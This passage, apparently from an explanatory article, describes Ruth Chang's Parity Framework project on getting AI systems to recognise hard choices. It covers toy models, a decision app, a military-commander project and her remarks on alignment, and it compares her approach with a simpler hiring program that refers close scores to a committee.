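The simulation demonstrates learning from such answers, but it involved no human subjects. Wang's ensemble is only a proposal. The Parity Framework is somewhere in between. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project, led by Chang and the roboticist Nick Hawes, that uses simplified "toy" models. Chang writes in a 2025 draft that the philosopher Kit Fine is supplying the mathematics to represent approximate differences in value between options, while engineers build a rule-based version and a language-model version.

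The team is also prototyping an app that would tell people whether a choice they face is hard, take them through the values involved and ask what they could commit to. Goodman leads a separate, early-stage project to develop personalised programs that help senior military commanders recognise hard choices.

Chang said in a February 2026 interview (*Ruth Chang*, Cherwell) that AI has to recognise hard cases to be aligned, that this will be expensive, and that her work addresses "a very small part" of the alignment problem. No published test seems to have compared a hiring program of her kind with a simpler one that consults the committee whenever two scores are close. The simpler program would refer Arun and Bing to the committee, but it would also refer Arun and a slightly more productive version of Arun, even though that choice is easy.
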